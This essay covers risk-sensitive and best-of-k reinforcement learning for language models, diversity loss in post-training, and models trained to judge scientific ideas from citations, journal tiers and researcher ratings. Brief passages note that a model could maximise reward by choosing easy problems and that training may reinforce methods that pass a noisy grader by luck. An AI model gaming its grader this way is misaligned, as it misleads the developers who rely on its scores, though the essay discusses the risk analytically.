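Take two policies, meaning two ways of choosing what to try. Policy A always scores 0.6. Policy B scores 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. Training on the average reward favours A, by 0.6 to 0.1. But if the operator makes 32 attempts and keeps the best, A still yields 0.6 while B yields

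1 − 0.9³² = 0.97

B is ahead with nine or more attempts, so anyone training a model needs to know how many attempts the operator can make. A laboratory that can run only one experiment should prefer A, while B is the better choice for a company that can run thousands of programs.

One formula covers both cases and everything between them:

(1/*b*) log E[exp(*bR*)]

*R* is the reward, E is the average over attempts, and *b* sets the appetite for risk. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, explain how the formula's value depends on *b*. When *b* is close to 0, the formula gives the average reward. As *b* grows, the value approaches the highest reward the policy can get, and for large negative *b* it approaches the lowest.

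| *b* | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

A's value is the same for every *b* because its score never varies. B overtakes it when *b* is about 5.7, because the exponential gives high scores more weight as *b* rises. At *b* = 1, a score of 1 gets 2.7 times the weight of a score of 0, and at *b* = 10 it gets about 22,000 times the weight. The right value of *b* depends on the scale of the scores, so a developer who switches from scores out of 1 to scores out of 100 has to divide *b* by 100 to keep the same appetite for risk.

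Raising *b* is a sensible way to make an agent bolder when only the best result counts. When results add up, the developer should instead correct the grader's scores and leave *b* close to 0. Many graders give 1 for any correct answer, whether it settles a textbook exercise or a famous conjecture, so a model that could choose its own problems would get the highest average reward by choosing exercises. If the grader scored results by their value, as in the report's first example, where a successful long shot is worth 100 and an incremental project is worth 1, average reward would already favour the long shot.

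A high *b* also makes penalties almost useless. Suppose every failed attempt by B breaks a rule, and the grader gives it −1 instead of 0. B's average reward falls from 0.1 to −0.8, but its value at *b* = 10 falls by less than 0.0001. A developer who trains for the best result therefore can't rely on penalties to prevent bad conduct, and the workflow has to block forbidden actions outright.

Training for the best result among many attempts also makes the grader's mistakes matter more. If a worthless method passes a check by luck in one attempt, training will reinforce whatever made it pass. A proof checker is therefore a much safer grader than a noisy benchmark.

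### Results of training for the best attempt

Jiang and colleagues first tried the formula on a simple choice among 100 options with fixed rewards. The best option was worth 1.0, but the model started out choosing almost only options near another one worth 0.6. With *b* below 4 it settled on the 0.6 option, and with *b* at 4 or more it found the best one. Beyond some point, however, a larger *b* slows learning. They also prove that a step of ordinary training can make the best option less likely when a decent option beats the average and gains probability at the expense of the others. When they used the formula to train five language models on mathematics, the models solved more problems when given many tries, and their accuracy on a single try stayed the same or improved.

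Developers can also reward the best of *k* attempts directly. The usual measure, pass@*k*, is the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) divided a model's answers into groups of *k* and gave every answer the best score in its group. A wrong answer grouped with a correct one gets full credit, so the model loses little reward by trying something unusual. Pass@*k* kept rising and pass@1 didn't fall. After a later round of ordinary training, the wider exploration led to better single answers, and a model with 7 billion parameters outperformed GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 on a set of puzzles.

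But *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a training step that raises pass@*k* lowers pass@1. This seems to happen because training for pass@*k* concentrates on hard problems, and pass@1 falls if what helps on those hurts on easier ones. Raising the success rate on a hard problem from 1% to 2% lifts the chance of at least one success in 32 tries from 28% to 48%, while going from 50% to 51% on an easier problem adds almost nothing. An operator who can make only one attempt per problem would lose some single-attempt success in exchange for an ability that never gets used.

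The closest application to research is *Learning to Discover at Test Time* by Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026). They argue that average performance doesn't matter when searching for a discovery, because a policy that nearly always does badly still succeeds if it beats the existing record once. Their system, TTT-Discover, keeps training a model while it works on one problem. In each of 50 rounds, the model makes 512 attempts, many of which build on earlier solutions, and training then favours the best of them. A run costs about $500.

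TTT-Discover uses the exponential formula but resets *b* for each starting solution. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) explains that the method chooses *b* so that the weights on the attempts differ from equal weights by a fixed amount. That amount is the same as if training ignored half the attempts and weighted the rest equally. As the attempts become more alike, *b* has to rise to keep the weights that far from equal.

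The table gives results from a competition to write the fastest GPU code for one calculation. Lower times are better.

| Method | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| Best human entry | 1,371 |
| TTT-Discover | 1,203 |
| The same with *b* fixed at 2 | 1,484 |
| The same, trained on average reward | 1,986 |
| The same search without training | 2,061 |
| TTT-Discover without building on earlier solutions | 5,274 |
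| 25,600 separate attempts without training | 5,352 |

Training on average reward worked barely better than no training, which supports the argument for rewarding the best attempt. But changing the reward made almost no difference unless the model could also build on earlier solutions. An operator who changed the reward but kept a workflow that starts from scratch each time would probably see little benefit. Each result comes from a single run, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that further tuning might improve the weaker versions.

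TTT-Discover set new records on most of the problems it attempted, but these problems were hardly long shots. On one Erdős problem, it lowered the best known bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876. The method needs a score that can improve in small steps, and a conjecture that is either proved or not has no such score. People also chose the problems and gave each a fixed budget, so the experiments can't show whether this training would make an agent choose more ambitious problems.

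### Whether ordinary training narrows the range of answers

A thousand attempts are worth little more than one if they are all alike, so operators need to know whether ordinary reinforcement learning makes a model repeat itself. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that the range of problems a model can solve often shrinks as training continues. The original model could already produce most of the trained models' solutions, and training had made those solutions more frequent.

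Later results fit this account, though the losses are modest. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's single-try accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, but the share of problems it solved within 64 tries fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a smaller model on 120 competition problems. Sixteen answers from the original model had 15.6 different openings on average, compared with 3.2 after training. Yet the trained model was right almost twice as often on a single try (19.3% against 10.0%) and still led after 16 tries (40% against 30%). Narrowing is a problem mainly for operators who make a great many attempts.

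Zhang and colleagues also found that much of the accuracy gain doesn't depend on the narrowing. They let the original model write each answer but substituted the trained model's top choice for the next token wherever the two models' top choices differed, about 4% of the time. This mixture kept 90% of the gain in single-try accuracy. With 256 tries, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. It takes more compute per attempt because both models have to run at every step.

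Some of the loss of variety blamed on reinforcement learning may also come from an earlier stage of training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open Olmo 3 models through each stage and measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. In one line of models, imitating worked examples from two other AI models removed 62% of the original variety, and later reinforcement learning restored 4 points. When developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the original model, 93% of the variety remained. Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, but correct answers also became less varied. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when the model is used can't fix this alone.

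An operator whose agents all propose the same thing may therefore need a different model, not a better prompt. Developers can also train the model further, and *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes training that makes a model's programs more varied. After this training, the six models that started with the least variety solved 2.8 to 21.5 percentage points more of the coding problems when allowed 100 or more tries.

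All these methods have trouble with very long shots, because training can't reinforce a success that never happens. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tried to train models to produce a particular text, rewarding them only for getting it right. A model that had first learned to produce it about 43% of the time improved, while one that practically never produced it learned nothing. If an attempt has one chance in a thousand of succeeding, 64 attempts will all fail 94% of the time. Average reward, best-of-*k* reward and the exponential formula then give the model equally little to learn from. A reward that favors risk-taking helps when success is rare but occurs during training. If it never occurs, the developer needs partial scores or easier versions of the problem.

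Nearly all of this evidence concerns how models answer questions they are given. A model whose solutions to competition problems have become less varied may or may not also propose less varied research questions.

### Learning taste from citations

No proof checker can grade a research idea, so training needs another grader. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations. They made 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million arXiv papers, matching the papers in each pair by narrow field and approximate date. One paper in each pair had at least eight more citations than the other, and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. Without the matching, an old paper in a large field would beat a recent one in a small field whatever their merits.

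A model called Scientific Judge was given the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers and reasoned about which had more citations. It was trained with rewards for correct predictions. On 1,000 new pairs with larger citation gaps, the best version was right 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training and slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 (81.6%). An answer counted as correct only if it stayed the same when the order of the papers was reversed. The model did about as well on papers from 2025, which came after its training data, and also improved at predicting reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference. Training still helped when both papers came from the same computer scientist, so the model wasn't simply recognising successful authors. Its accuracy on biology papers was lower, at 70.6%.

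Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train an idea generator, Scientific Thinker. The generator reads a paper and writes several follow-up ideas, and the judge compares every pair of ideas. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins, so an idea that wins six of seven gets 0.86. After training, a panel of three language models preferred the larger generator's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time.

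Most of that gain may not come from citations. When Tong and colleagues used an untrained model as the judge, the resulting generator still beat the original 73% of the time. Citation training therefore added 8.5 percentage points, or 12.5 on papers published after the training period. Against three strong models, the generator won 54.2% of contests on average but lost to Gemini 3 Pro. Nobody carried out the ideas, and Si and colleagues' experiment showed how much opinions of AI ideas can change once someone carries them out.

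### Learning taste from journal decisions

Citations take years to accumulate and depend partly on where a paper appears. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, therefore used journals' decisions to publish instead. They sorted journals in eight social sciences into four tiers and reduced each paper to a short pitch with its question and theory but no methods or results. They trained models to predict the tier from the pitch.

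The management test had 120 pitches, 30 from each tier, so guessing would score 25%. The best trained model scored 59.2%, while eleven leading models from March 2026 averaged 31.1%. A panel of 48 journal editors and board members scored 41.6% by majority vote, excluding 31 pitches with tied votes. In the other seven fields, the best trained models scored between 55% and 85.5%, but Gong and colleagues recruited human experts only in management.

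These figures probably exaggerate the difference in judgment. The trained models had seen 4,479 labelled management pitches, while each editor rated eight pitches without such practice. Each pitch also had only about three expert ratings, so the majority vote was weak. The leading models often failed because they rated pitches too highly, and six of the eleven never put a pitch in the lowest tier. The gap was much smaller when the task was to choose the better of two pitches, which doesn't depend on where the tiers begin. One trained model got 84.3% right, compared with 76% for the same model before training and 77.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

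The trained models' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy. They were right 94.6% of the time, on average across the eight fields, on the tenth of pitches where they were most confident. Gong and colleagues suggest using such models to sort submissions, with people reviewing the uncertain cases. This is risky for long shots because the models are predicting what journals would do. If journals reliably undervalue a certain kind of work, a well-trained model will reject it with high confidence, and no person will review it.

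### Learning one researcher's taste

An operator may prefer a particular scientist's taste to a whole field's. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, asked two PhD researchers to rate 2,000 AI-written ideas each. Three language models, treated as researchers with tastes of their own, rated the same ideas. For each of the five raters, the team trained a model to predict the ratings and used it to reward an idea generator. Before this model scored an idea, another model rewrote the idea in neutral language so that persuasive wording alone wouldn't earn a higher reward.

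The two researchers had fairly similar tastes. A model trained on either one's ratings predicted the other's preferences about 75% of the time. A model trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings was right only 54% of the time for one researcher and 46% for the other, although it also used different background material. This is a reason not to substitute one AI model's opinion for a scientist's. The results for the generators were less convincing. One researcher preferred the matching generator's ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 of 30 pairs, and the other in 17 of 30. Someone with no preference would choose the generator's idea in at least 19 of 30 pairs about 10% of the time.

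The reward in TIGER is also biased against long shots. It subtracts up to one point each for problems with faithfulness, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. An idea of the highest significance that is nearly impossible to carry out loses a full point, while an easy idea of middling significance loses half a point. A larger payoff can't make up the difference, because the penalty for low significance is capped at one point. The quality checks are still necessary. When Gu and colleagues removed them, one of the language models picked the full system's ideas in 69 of 76 comparisons. An operator who wanted bolder ideas could keep the checks for faithfulness and coherence but multiply the chance of success by the payoff instead of adding up penalties.

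### Would these judges back a neglected idea?

Citations, journal decisions and personal ratings all record what people already reward. Funders' reviewers penalise risky work, and a model trained on similar decisions may learn to do the same. Gong and colleagues warn that their models may inherit a bias towards incremental work and dominant schools of thought. Scientific Thinker may also stay close to popular topics, because all the papers it trained on were highly cited ones from 2025.

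Comparing papers in pairs would discourage long shots even if citations measured value perfectly. Suppose a safe paper always gets 50 citations, while a bold one gets 1,000 with probability 0.1 and 5 otherwise. The bold paper averages 104.5, about twice as many, but the safe paper wins the comparison 90% of the time. A judge that learns to predict the winner should choose the safe paper, and a generator rewarded for winning should propose more like it. The label records only which paper won, so a margin of 950 citations counts the same as a margin of 45.

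Neither Tong and colleagues nor Gong and colleagues report a test on neglected or late-recognised work. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers gain few citations at first. Their test on papers from 2025 used citation counts from July 2026, when the oldest papers were about 19 months old. Highly novel papers tend to overtake others in citations only from the fourth year, so the judge could score well on that test while misjudging every paper that is recognised late.

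A direct test would pair papers from the same field and month, where one was better recognized after three years and the other after fifteen. A modern language model's training data probably cover the second paper's eventual success, so a fair test needs a model whose training data stop before that recognition came.

Developers could try several remedies, which correct different faults:

- **Later citation counts** would give credit to slow successes, but they require old papers, and standards change. A management model that Gong and colleagues trained on papers from 2015–2020 scored 46.7% on recent ones, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer papers.
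- **A different question** would deal with the bias in the pairs. The judge could estimate the chance that a paper reaches the top 1% of its field, using the same data. It would still miss work that the field never recognised.
- **A lottery** among ideas that pass a basic check, as in Austria's 1000 Ideas programme, limits the damage from a biased judge even if nobody knows what the bias is. It also spends money on more mediocre ideas.
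- **Records of researchers' decisions** would show which options a scientist considered and dropped, which published papers leave out. Anthropic already uses such moments to test its models. Without the later outcomes, though, a model would learn the scientist's caution along with the skill.
- **Results of the agents' own projects**, including a random sample of those the judge rejected, would supply evidence about neglected ideas that no archive contains. This is practical only where attempts are quick to run and check.

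An operator can judge proposals differently in different parts of the budget. For incremental work, a field's past preferences are a reasonable guide, and a model trained on them could rank the proposals. In the reserve for long shots, the same model should have less influence. It could flag ideas that merely repeat earlier work, with pilots assigned by lottery among the other ideas that pass a soundness check.
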